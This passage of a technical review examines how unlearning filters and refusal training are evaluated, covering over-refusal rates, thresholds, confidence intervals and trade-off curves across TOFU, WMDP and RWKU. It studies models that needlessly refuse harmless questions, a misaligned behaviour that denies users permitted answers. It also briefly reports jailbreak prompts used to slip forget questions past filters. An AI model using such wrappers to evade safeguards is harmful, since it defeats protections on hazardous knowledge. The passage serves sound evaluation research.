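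Even that figure depends on which rules are active. With only the rules for the 10% level, ICCU refused 3.6% of Retain90 and 95.5% of the forget questions. Adding the rules for the two smaller levels introduced no new authors, yet refusals fell to 0.6% of Retain90 and 92.5% of the forget questions, possibly because the language model receives only the three nearest rules, so extra rules about the same authors can displace others. Pan and Wang's description of ICCU as free of interference between requests seems too strong, although the interference mostly helped here.

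The mislabelling is easy to avoid. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) redefines the retain set after each request as everything that no request has yet covered. Pan and Wang also avoid it in a longer test, with 20 requests of 5 authors each and the other 100 authors as a fixed retain set. Over-refusal rises from 2% after the first request to 5% after the last, when ICCU holds 400 rules. Final coverage is between 93% and 100% on every request. These figures are better for judging how ICCU performs as the forget set grows.

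### Harmless questions that resemble forget questions

A retain set can be correctly labelled and still be too easy. Pan and Wang give one over-refusal rate for MMLU, pooled over its 57 subjects, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. If the subjects were equal in size, a filter that refused every question on virology and computer security and none on anything else would have an over-refusal rate of 2/57, or 3.5%, close to ICCU's 3.3% with Qwen3-14B. The pooled rate can't distinguish a filter that makes occasional mistakes in every subject from one that refuses every question in two subjects.

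Overall accuracy can hide large losses in subjects close to the forgotten material. In the RMU results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, overall MMLU accuracy fell by one point, but virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level, and computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Averaging refusal rates can hide the same kind of difference, so a study of hazardous knowledge should report the neighbouring subjects separately.

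Thaker and colleagues attribute their filter's success to WMDP consisting of expert questions, while MMLU mostly does not. A filter could achieve good refusal rates on both sets by detecting difficulty or biology, without recognising any hazard. A better retain set would include expert questions on harmless biology.

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with some of this in mind. They arranged its tests by distance from the forget set, with the other invented authors nearest, real authors farther away and world facts farthest. Pan and Wang use only the nearest test. But the invented authors in that test are still different people from those in the forget set, with different names, so a keyword search can tell them apart.

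Bae and colleagues built a filter that compares each question with stored deletion requests and refuses if the similarity reaches a threshold. For every benchmark, they reworded the forget questions and generated extra retain questions that resemble forget questions in wording but differ in meaning. Without the rewording, they note, the filter could reach 100% coverage and near-zero over-refusal with a threshold that only identical questions meet, which would make it a lookup table.

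The RETURN benchmark concerns real people with Wikipedia pages, and the task is to forget some facts about a person and keep the rest. Keyword search would fail on this task because the same name appears in both sets of facts. It is also closer to what someone who asks for deletion might want, such as removing a home address but not a published book.

Over-refusal can also be measured with general tests, such as the harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench, a larger collection of the same kind. Neither Pan and Wang nor Thaker and colleagues use them. SafeEraser, an unlearning benchmark for models that handle both images and text, does include a refusal rate on safe questions. Such tests suit the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, where a filter may refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. They would reveal little about a filter for TOFU, which is most likely to err by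 confusing two novelists.

### How many questions the rates rest on

ICCU's coverage of 0.975 at TOFU's 1% level means that it refused 39 questions out of 40. If those 40 were a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.87 to 1.00. (The lower end is the rate at which 39 or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time.) The familiar approximation,

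$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of questions, gives 0.93 to 1.02. It is unreliable near 0 and 1, where good refusal rates ought to be, and an exact interval is safer. The trained classifier refused all 40, for an interval of 0.91 to 1.00. There is no basis for ranking the two on coverage at this level.

The larger sets give more precise rates. At the 10% level, ICCU's rate of 0.925 on 400 questions has a confidence interval of roughly 0.90 to 0.95, while the 3.1% rate on MMLU's 14,000 questions is accurate to within 0.3 percentage points. *Distribution Preference Optimization* lists 400 retain questions for every TOFU level. With that many questions, a study could report an over-refusal rate of 3% when the true rate was anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.2%.

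These intervals treat the questions as independent, which TOFU's are not. The 40 questions at the 1% level concern only two authors, and a filter that recognises an author's name will probably catch all 20 questions about that author. Survey statisticians allow for such clusters by replacing $n$ with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per author and $\rho$ measures how strongly results for the same author agree. Even a modest $\rho$ of 0.1 reduces the 40 questions to the equivalent of about 14, and with complete agreement only 2 are left. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) runs all its adversarial and multilingual tests at this level, so its results on those tests describe two invented people. More questions about the same two authors would barely help. More authors would, and the 100 in the longer ICCU test are worth more than the extra decimal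 places in the main table.

A study needs more questions to measure rarer errors. If a filter refuses none of $n$ independent retain questions, the 95% upper limit on its over-refusal rate is about $3/n$. A study would therefore need about 3,000 harmless questions, with no refusals, to show that over-refusal is below 0.1%, the rate at which half the refusals would be correct in the one-in-1,000 example. MMLU has that many questions, but the sets of harmless questions written to resemble forget questions would need that many too.

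## How does a filter's threshold move the trade-off?

Most filters compute a score for each question, such as its distance from the forget material, and compare that score with a threshold to decide whether to refuse. Coverage and over-refusal both rise as the threshold is loosened, because the filter refuses more questions. A single pair of rates therefore shows only one of the many trade-offs possible with the same filter.

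### The trade-off curve

Consider a filter that refuses every question whose distance from the stored forget material is at most $t$. Suppose that the distances of forget questions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.05, and that those of retain questions follow one with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.08. The numbers are hypothetical, but they give the filter a realistic problem, because a few forget questions lie farther away than the nearest retain questions. Coverage $C$ and over-refusal $O$ are the shares of the two distributions at or below the threshold:

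$$C(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - 0.25}{0.05}\right), \qquad O(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - 0.50}{0.08}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Threshold | Coverage | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.314 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.332 | 95% | 1.8% |
| 0.366 | 99% | 4.7% |
| 0.405 | 99.9% | 11.6% |

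The plot of $C$ against $O$ is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.996 here, which means that a random forget question lies closer than a random retain question 99.6% of the time. Reaching 99% coverage still requires refusing 4.7% of the retain questions. Over-refusal also rises faster as coverage increases. Going from 90% to 95% coverage adds 0.8 percentage points of over-refusal, going from 95% to 99% adds 2.9, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 6.9.

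The best place to stop depends on what each kind of error costs. As before, let $\pi$ be the share of forget questions among users' questions, $c_m$ the cost of answering one, and $c_o$ the cost of a needless refusal. If $p_F(t)$ and $p_R(t)$ are the heights of the forget and retain distributions at distance $t$, the cheapest threshold satisfies

$$\frac{p_F(t)}{p_R(t)} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{c_o}{c_m}.$$

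The best threshold minimizes the total harm from leaked answers and needless refusals. At that threshold, a slight increase would prevent as much harm from leaks as it would add from needless refusals. If one question in 1,000 is a forget question and a leaked answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold is 0.315, which gives 90% coverage and 1.0% over-refusal. If a leaked answer is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold rises to 0.354, which gives 98% coverage and 3.4% over-refusal.

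A designer could instead choose the threshold that maximises F1, but that threshold depends heavily on the share of forget questions in the test set. With equal numbers of forget and retain questions, F1 is highest at a threshold of about 0.355, where coverage is 98% and over-refusal is 3.5%. If one question in 1,000 is a forget question, F1 is highest at about 0.244, where the filter catches only 45% of forget questions. A threshold tuned on a balanced benchmark is therefore far too high to maximise F1 when forget questions are that rare.

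A filter's threshold sets its position on a trade-off curve, and the curve itself depends on the score the threshold is applied to. Pan and Wang tried replacing the distance to the nearest cluster centre with the average distance to the nearest two, three, four or five. With five centres instead of one, ICCU's coverage of the WMDP biology questions fell from 96.8% to 93.3%, and its refusals of MMLU questions rose from 3.1% to 3.8%. A change of threshold alone could not have made both rates worse, because it raises or lowers them together.

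Bae and colleagues try to improve the curve by training the embedding model behind their filter, CURaTE. They take questions from a general question-answering dataset and have a language model write a paraphrase of each one, along with a question that has similar wording but a different meaning. For a pair of questions at distance $d$, the training loss is proportional to

$$y\,d^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\, m-d)^2,$$

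where $y$ is 1 if the two questions mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. The first term pulls paraphrases together. The second pushes the lookalikes apart until they are a distance $m$ from each other, and then stops. If the training carries over to new topics, fewer harmless questions will lie close to a stored request, and any given coverage will cost less over-refusal. The training uses no forget or retain questions from the benchmarks, so a new deletion request doesn't require a new embedding model.

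### Setting the threshold from the forget questions

ICCU's threshold comes from the forget side. It is the running maximum of the distances that cover 95% of each request's own questions:

$$\tau_T = \max_{t \le T} q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the 95th percentile for request $t$. The order of the requests makes no difference to the final threshold, and a new request doesn't require the old data.

The drawback is that one request with widely scattered questions raises the threshold for every topic. Suppose the first request has a 95th percentile of 0.332, as in the example above, and a later one has 0.366. The filter then uses 0.366 around the first request's material too, and over-refusal there rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. A separate threshold for each request would prevent this.

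Withdrawing a request takes more than deleting its rules, which Pan and Wang say is enough. The threshold is a running maximum and doesn't come back down by itself, so the system would also have to keep every request's percentile and recalculate the threshold.

Over-refusal can grow even if the threshold stays put, because ICCU and CURaTE judge each question by the nearest stored material, and new requests can only bring that closer. If each of $N$ stored requests had an independent chance $p$ of wrongly catching a given harmless question, the chance that at least one would do so is

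$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a filter has a one in 10,000 chance, $p$, of wrongly matching a harmless question to any given unlearning request, and these errors are independent, it will refuse 9.5% of harmless questions after 1,000 requests. The refusal rate should grow more slowly in practice because the same harmless questions tend to resemble several requests. Pan and Wang's results on MMLU show this overlap. ICCU refused 1.9% of the questions with only its biology rules, 3.0% with only its cybersecurity rules and 1.3% with only its chemistry rules. With all three it refused 3.1%, half of the 6.2% it would have refused if each set of rules had caught different questions.

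### Setting the threshold from other text

The alternative is to fix the false-alarm rate and accept whatever coverage results. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) does this with Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). DSG uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. DSG selects features that are much more active on forget text than on retain text. The score $\rho(x)$ is the share of tokens in a text $x$ that activate at least one of these features. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this score on Wikipedia text, so about 5% of that text scores above it. When a question scores above the threshold, DSG sets the selected features to a large negative value and lets the model answer instead of refusing.

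Muhamed and colleagues support the threshold with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two explanations of the same data. Let $p_F(x)$ and $p_R(x)$ be the probabilities of the text under the forget and retain distributions. Their theorem says that the rule "act if $\rho(x)$ exceeds the threshold" has the highest possible coverage for its false-alarm rate, provided that

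$$\frac{p_F(x)}{p_R(x)} = g(\rho(x))$$

for some function $g$ that never decreases.

This condition has two requirements. One is that a higher score must never make a text less likely to be a forget text. Even the worked example breaks the corresponding rule for distances. Because the forget distribution is narrower, the ratio of the two heights peaks at a distance of 0.09 and falls again closer to zero. This is harmless because the ratio is still about 1,800 at zero, compared with only 3.7 at the 95% threshold, so the filter should refuse questions at distances below 0.09 anyway.

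The other, much stronger demand is that the ratio depend on the text only through $\rho$, so two texts with the same share of active tokens must be equally indicative of forget material. A passage about vaccinating poultry and one about making a virus more contagious could both activate selected features on 40% of their tokens, and they would then need to have the same ratio. In practice, which features are active probably carries information too, and a classifier that used it could achieve higher coverage at the same false-alarm rate. The theorem is correct under its stated assumption, but it doesn't show that DSG's score is the best one.

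The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only for text like the Wikipedia sample. Muhamed and colleagues found that the threshold separated WMDP biology questions from MMLU questions well. DSG reduced accuracy to 29.6% on 522 biology questions that the original model answered correctly regardless of option order, while accuracy on 305 similarly selected MMLU questions remained at 99.3%. But the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so this result doesn't show whether DSG also interferes with harmless microbiology.

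In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) describe GUARD-IT, which measures the cosine similarity between each question and clusters of forget material. If the similarity reaches 0.55, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations away from the direction associated with the forget material, so with a higher threshold it intervenes on fewer questions. Turani and colleagues chose 0.55 because 5,000 samples of general web text fell well below it, and they did not tune it on the retain set. In TOFU, the similarities of retain questions peak at around 0.42, but some exceed the threshold because the retain and forget sets both concern invented authors. In a test at the 5% level, the gate that decides whether to intervene fired on 86% of forget questions and 1% of held-out questions.

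Turani and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at different steering strengths. At 0.3 and below, the gate fired on many retain questions, and usefulness and fluency declined as steering became stronger. At 0.5 and above, both held up at every strength, although the method suppressed slightly less of the forgotten material near the boundary. Results at 0.5 and 0.6 were nearly the same, so the exact choice of 0.55 matters little on this test.

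However, this sweep does not measure over-refusal. A user always loses the answer when a filter wrongly refuses a question, but when GUARD-IT fires by mistake, the damage depends on the steering strength, and a weak rotation may leave a correct answer intact. A stable usefulness score could therefore mean that the gate rarely fired on retain questions or that it often fired without doing much harm, and only the firing rate can distinguish the two.

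When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and the clusters, so that every question received the same steering, the usefulness score of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.60 to zero. In another test, they kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. Each of the three Llama models had the same usefulness score as with steering, which suggests that the gate, rather than what it triggers, protected the other questions.

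They also replaced the embedding model with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share, and got a similar trade-off. Simple word matching can therefore work about as well as an embedding model on TOFU, much as a search for authors' names did for Thaker and colleagues.

### Calibrating on labelled questions

A designer who has examples of both kinds of question can choose a threshold that takes both errors into account. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a classifier that gives the probability $p(f \mid x)$ that a question $x$ concerns forget material. When the classifier flags a question, their method, ECO, distorts the question's internal representation before the model answers it. They argue that the boundary between the two kinds of question is too fuzzy for the default threshold of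 0.5, so they consider two replacements and use whichever works better in a given experiment.

The simpler way to set the threshold is to try different values on a separate calibration set and keep the one with the lowest false-positive and false-negative rates. Lowering one rate usually raises the other, so the designer still has to decide how to weigh them.

The other is conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from a target error rate $\alpha$. For each of $n$ calibration questions, ECO calculates how unlikely the classifier considered the correct label,

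$$s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is either "forget" or "retain". It then puts these scores in ascending order and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat q$. For a new question, every label whose score is at most $\hat q$ goes into a set of plausible labels, and ECO treats the question as a forget question if "forget" is in the set.

Suppose there are 199 calibration questions and the target error rate is 5%. The cut-off is then the 190th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, "forget" counts as plausible whenever its probability is at least 0.3, so the procedure amounts to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

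Conformal prediction guarantees that the correct label will be in the set for at least 95% of new questions, as long as they come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. But when fewer than 5% of the questions are forget questions, the guarantee could hold even if the filter missed all of them. The guarantee also doesn't limit over-refusal, because a retain question can have both labels in its set, and ECO will then treat it as a forget question.

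A designer who wants guaranteed coverage should calculate the cut-off from forget questions alone, using questions that played no part in building the filter. Pan and Wang's 95th percentile cut-off is similar, but they calculate it from the questions they used to build the clusters. The guarantee also requires future questions to resemble the calibration questions. Liu and colleagues similarly assume that attackers' prompts come from the same distribution.

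### Adding a second check

ICCU's rule check is a second way to reduce over-refusal. Pan and Wang tested the rule check and the distance check separately with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table's first three columns give coverage, and the last gives over-refusal.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.939 | 0.274 |
| Distance only | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.050 |
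| Both | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.031 |

ICCU refuses few harmless questions mainly because of its distance check. Without it, the language model compares every MMLU question with the three nearest rules, however distant, and refuses 27.4% of the questions. The distance check also saves time, since most harmless questions never reach the language model. An MMLU question took 45 milliseconds on average with both checks and 139 with rules only.

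The rule check reduces over-refusal on MMLU from 5.0% to 3.1%. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag only 0.274 × 0.050, or 1.4%, of the questions. But the rule check also flagged 62% of the questions that the distance check wrongly flagged, compared with about 26% of those it let through. This overlap is expected, because a harmless question about viruses is likely both to be close to the biology clusters and to match a rule about dangerous pathogens. Some of the shared false alarms may be reasonable refusals, since MMLU includes virology and computer security.

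Requiring both checks to agree also lowers coverage. In biology, the distance check alone missed 1.2% of forget questions and the rule check alone missed 2.2%. Requiring both missed 3.2%, nearly the sum, because the two checks rarely missed the same question. Adding the rule check to the distance check reduces over-refusal by 1.9 percentage points and coverage by 2.0 points. If one question in 1,000 is a forget question, adding it is worthwhile only if a leaked answer is less than about 950 times as bad as a needless refusal. For knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the distance check alone may be the better filter.

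The exchange is worse on TOFU. At the 10% level, the rule check lowered over-refusal from 0.9% to 0.6% and coverage from 97.3% to 92.5%. (Those figures can't all come from the same setup. The distance check missed 2.7% of forget questions and the rule check 2.8%, so together they should have missed at most 5.5%, not 7.5%.)

The rule check is more useful when the distance threshold is badly set. Pan and Wang varied the threshold from 0.20 to 0.45. With only the distance check, refusals of MMLU questions rose sharply as the threshold loosened, but with both checks they stayed relatively flat. A designer who can't measure over-refusal in advance might reasonably accept some lost coverage in exchange for this protection. The protection is limited, however, because at a loose enough threshold every question reaches the rule check, and over-refusal is then the 27.4% in the first row of the table.

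These comparisons are not quite fair, because a stricter threshold could also reduce the distance check's over-refusal. A better test would tighten the threshold until the distance check refused 3.1% of MMLU questions, like the full system, and then compare their coverage.

### When the questions change and the threshold does not

A threshold that works for one kind of question may be wrong for another. Pan and Wang machine-translated the TOFU questions into six languages and tested ICCU and the trained classifier on them without changing either filter. The table lists coverage, then over-refusal, for the 10% level, the only level whose retain set appears to contain no forgotten authors.

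| | Trained classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.925 / 0.006 |
| Spanish | 0.717 / 0.010 | 0.940 / 0.009 |
| French | 0.492 / 0.001 | 0.938 / 0.018 |
| Italian | 0.170 / 0.000 | 0.937 / 0.014 |
| Portuguese | 0.115 / 0.000 | 0.925 / 0.010 |
| Russian | 0.113 / 0.002 | 0.945 / 0.049 |
| Chinese | 0.067 / 0.006 | 0.907 / 0.277 |

The classifier misses more forget questions in every other language, including Portuguese, because their scores fall below the threshold. ICCU's over-refusal rises noticeably in Russian and Chinese.

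At the 1% level, translation into Portuguese lowers the classifier's coverage from 100% to 32.5% and its refusal rate on retain questions from 9.7% to 0.8%. The drop in refusals isn't an improvement, because most of the lost refusals were correct. The retain set probably includes the 360 questions about forgotten authors described earlier. In Portuguese, the classifier refused about 46 of the 400 forget questions at the 10% level, 13 of which belong to the 1% level. The remaining 33 make up 0.8% of the retain set, which is the entire reported rate.

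A looser threshold might fix some of this, depending on whether translation merely shifted the scores or also mixed up the two kinds of question. A rough estimate is possible if both sets of scores are normal with the same spread. The separation between their means, measured in standard deviations, is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(C) - \Phi^{-1}(O),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. In French, the separation is about 3.1. A threshold loose enough to allow 1% over-refusal would therefore raise coverage from 49% to roughly three quarters. In Chinese, the separation is only about 1.0, and even 50% coverage would require over-refusal of about 16%. The French classifier mainly needs a new threshold, but the Chinese one needs a better score.

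The distance threshold alone can't explain why ICCU wrongly refuses so many Chinese retain questions. ICCU refuses only if the language model also finds a matching rule, so the rule check must have wrongly flagged at least 27.7% of these questions. Used alone, the rule check flagged 14.6% of the English retain questions. Either the language model is worse at applying the rules to Chinese questions, or the embedding model selects more misleading rules for them.

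Changing a prompt to defeat the filter can also change the score it receives. Turani and colleagues put forget questions inside seven kinds of jailbreak prompt, such as an instruction to play an unrestricted AI, and the share that triggered their gate fell from 86% to 74%. Pan and Wang tried two such prompts on ICCU, and coverage at the 10% level rose from 92.5% to 94.0% and 95.0%. Over-refusal was 0.9% with each prompt, compared with 0.6% without them. Both studies left the question intact inside the jailbreak, which makes it easier for a filter to catch than a question that never names the author.

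### Thresholds set on the test questions

A filter's rates are also less informative if its threshold is chosen using the same questions that test it. Pan and Wang's 95% rule uses the same forget questions as their tests, and the retain questions may also have influenced some of their thresholds.

The evidence comes from the paper's tests of different embedding models and numbers of clusters. With a single request, the 95% rule should always give the distance check a coverage of 95%. But in all 20 biology tests with KaLM-Embedding and llama-embed-nemotron, the distance check refused exactly 5.0% of MMLU questions, and its coverage ranged from 98.2% to 100%. In the biology tests where it refused more than 5.0% of MMLU questions, its coverage was exactly 95.0%. Choosing the looser of two thresholds, one that catches 95% of forget questions and one that catches 5% of retain questions, would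 produce this pattern.

The result of one TOFU test is especially hard to explain otherwise. The test divides 40 forget questions into 40 clusters, so each question should be its own cluster centre, and its distance from that centre should be zero. The 95th percentile of these distances would also be zero, so the distance check should refuse a retain question only if it is an exact copy of a forget question. Yet with the embedding model bge-m3, the check refused 5.0% of the retain questions.

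Pan and Wang say they used the 95% rule for their main experiments, so they may have used a different rule in these tests. If so, the 5.0% for the distance check in the WMDP table above could be a target rather than a result. The reduction to 3.1% would still be a real effect of the rule check. The main TOFU results don't show the same pattern.

ICCU's coverage also depends on the number of clusters. With KaLM-Embedding, it ranged from 66.9% to 93.9% on the chemistry questions across ten settings, although Pan and Wang call ICCU robust to this choice. Their result for the chemistry rules alone, 93.9% coverage and 1.3% over-refusal, matches the best of the ten. Their biology result also matches the best setting for that embedding model, though that setting uses a different proportion of clusters. If they picked the settings after seeing these results, the reported rates are somewhat optimistic.

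Other studies keep the test questions more separate. For WMDP, Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on synthetic questions and did not use the real ones until the final evaluation. Muhamed and colleagues built DSG from research papers, code and Wikipedia text, without the WMDP questions. But their main table reports the configuration with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy, so the test results still influenced their choice of configuration.

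Testing a distance threshold on the same questions used to build the clusters can considerably overstate its coverage. If each cluster contains 20 questions, every question makes up one-twentieth of the centre from which the filter measures its distance. A new question on the same topic doesn't contribute to the centre, so it tends to lie farther away. In the worked example, correcting for this would increase the average forget distance from 0.25 to between 0.26 and 0.28, depending on whether the filter rescales the centres to unit length. Coverage at the 0.332 threshold would then be between 85% and 92%, instead of 95%. To measure coverage on new questions, researchers could divide the forget questions into three parts and use one to build the clusters, one to set the threshold and one to test the filter.

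## Why does training a model to refuse spread to questions it should answer?

Which questions a model refuses after refusal training depends on all its weights, and therefore on which examples it saw in training and how strongly they changed it. Unlike a filter, the model has no threshold that a designer can adjust to make it refuse less.

### What the training loss leaves open

Designers can weight the two losses of refusal training,

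$$\lambda_F\, L(D_f^{\text{idk}}, w) + \lambda_R\, L(D_r, w),$$

so that $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ set the importance of the forget and retain sides. For a forget question $x$ and a refusal sentence with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the first loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_w(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

and nothing in it specifies why the model should refuse. Suppose that the forget set consists of 20 questions about Carmen Montenegro. The model can reach the same low loss by refusing questions that name her, questions about any novelist's life, or all questions.

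A toy model shows how refusals spread. Let the log-odds of a refusal be the sum of three parts: one that applies to every question, one to questions about a novelist's life, and one to questions that name Montenegro. The log-odds start at −6 for all questions (a 0.2% chance of refusal), and training continues until they reach +3 on forget questions (95%). All three parts apply to each forget question, so gradient descent raises them equally, by 3 each. Only the first two apply to a question about another novelist's life, so its log-odds rise by 6, to 0, and the model refuses it half the time.

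Retain questions limit the spread of refusal only if they share the misleading features. The table shows the toy model's refusal rates when training also keeps some retain questions at their original log-odds.

| Retain questions in training | Montenegro | Another novelist | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Unrelated questions | 95% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Questions about other novelists | 95% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

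Real models show signs of the same problem. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse 300 questions about a famous person. The model's overlap with the true answers fell from 70.3 to 43.0 on ordinary questions about that person, but only from 85.6 to 77.1 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had apparently tied refusal partly to the form of the question.

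The cue can also be a single word. *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces JensUn, a method that trains a model towards the refusal "No idea". In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used JensUn to remove knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster from a small Llama model, then asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. The JensUn model's answer began with "No", the first word of the trained refusal, and falsely claimed that the word has no double "l".

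In that experiment, accuracy on general knowledge rose slightly after unlearning. But accuracy fell from 36% to 24% on unrelated questions with the same form as the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. It fell from 70% to 64% on unrelated questions that contained words from the forgotten topic. Judging by the percentages, there were about 50 questions of each kind, so the second drop is only three questions.

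### What takes the place of a threshold

In the toy model, further training acts like a looser threshold. With unrelated retain questions, raising the log-odds on forget questions from +3 to +5 increases coverage from 95% to 99%, but increases refusals of questions about other novelists from 18% to 38%. In practice, designers use the loss weights, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of steps to control how far training goes. Changing any of these requires retraining the model.

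JensUn's experiments show what these settings do. On forget questions, its target is "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the true answer. On retain questions, its target is the original model's own probabilities for each next token. In both cases, JensUn measures the distance between the model's distribution $P$ and the target $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

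where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The reason for this choice is the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the next refusal token. At the model's output scores, the gradient of the ordinary loss has size $2(1-q)$, while that of JensUn's loss has size

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

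If $q$ is 0.01, the two sizes are 1.98 and 0.05. The retain gradient is zero at this point because the model still matches the original, so with the ordinary loss, the first updates push hard towards refusal with nothing to oppose them. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both losses removed nearly all the forgotten answers, but retain accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the KL version and only to 56.0% with JensUn. This explanation may be incomplete because the experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates by the size of recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small update.

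Changing the retain weight gave an uneven trade-off. The next table shows results from a longer training run with the forget weight fixed at 1. The first row is the share of forget questions that the model still answered correctly under at least one wording.

| Retain weight | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget questions still answered | 0% | 1% | 2% | 38% | 48% | 76% |
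| Retain accuracy | 49.2% | 49.1% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

Raising the weight from 2 to 3, as a designer might do to reduce needless refusals, brought back much of the forgotten knowledge while increasing retain accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Changing the learning rate traded forgetting against retention more predictably. On RWKU, a benchmark that requires models to forget real famous people, raising JensUn's learning rate from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ reduced the share of fill-in-the-blank forget items the model still answered from 16.3% to 7.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on the corresponding retain items from 40.8% to 29.2%. Too little training leaves both almost unchanged. In the same comparison, plain refusal training at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ barely changed retain accuracy, and the model still answered 89.1% of the fill-in-the-blank forget items, down from 91.0%.

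Training for longer can reduce the damage to questions the model should answer. JensUn removed all the answers the model was meant to forget within 100 steps, but the model had drifted from its original behaviour on retain questions during the first 50. That drift shrank until about step 175, when accuracy on the retain questions used in training was back at its original level. Stopping as soon as the model had forgotten the targeted answers would have left it worse on questions it should answer.

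All these results are accuracies, so they don't separate a needless refusal from a wrong answer.

### Refusals on neighbouring topics

*Unlearning That Lasts* also counts refusals directly. Its forget set has 100 questions about five historical events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain), the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. The retain questions are about related subjects, such as Apollo 11 or the eruption that buried Pompeii. The JensUn model received 400 of these retain questions, each in its original wording and nine paraphrases, for a total of 4,000 responses.

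Of those responses, 3.4% were refusals in style and another 0.8% repeated fragments of the trained refusal, for a total of 4.2%. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared, so an exact-match detector would have found no over-refusal.

The average hides large differences between topics:

| Retain questions related to | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
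| Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| Cod Wars | 9.0% |

Questions about subjects near the Cod Wars drew refusals 18 times as often as questions about space missions. There is no separate figure for questions related to the Battle of Talas. If each of the five events had 80 of the 400 questions, the overall rate implies a Talas rate between about 4% and 8%, depending on whether the topic rates include the repeated fragments. That would be the second-highest rate of the five.

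The refusals also cluster on particular questions. The model answered 88.2% of the questions in all ten wordings and refused the remaining 47 or so in an average of three or four wordings each. If the refusals had been spread randomly across the 4,000 responses, roughly a third of the questions would have had at least one. Someone interested in one of the refused questions could therefore get repeated refusals, even though most users would notice nothing.

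JensUn may not have caused all of these refusals. The original model answered only 52.6% of these questions correctly, and it may already have declined some of them, perhaps more often on obscure subjects such as the Cod Wars. The study gives no refusal rate for the original model, so we can't tell how many refusals JensUn added.

### Keeping the answer more likely than the refusal

One remedy is to make the model prefer the true answer to a refusal on every retain question. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) propose this in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Their method, IDK+AP, combines refusal training on "I don't know" sentences with an answer-preservation loss. For a retain question $x$ with answer $y$ and a sampled refusal $z$, the added loss is the average of

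$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_w(z \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds to the ratio. The loss is small when the answer is much more likely than the refusal.

The gradient shows how it works. Each retain question pushes the answer up and the refusal down with a weight of

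$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(p_w(y \mid x) / p_w(z \mid x)\right)^{\beta}}.$$

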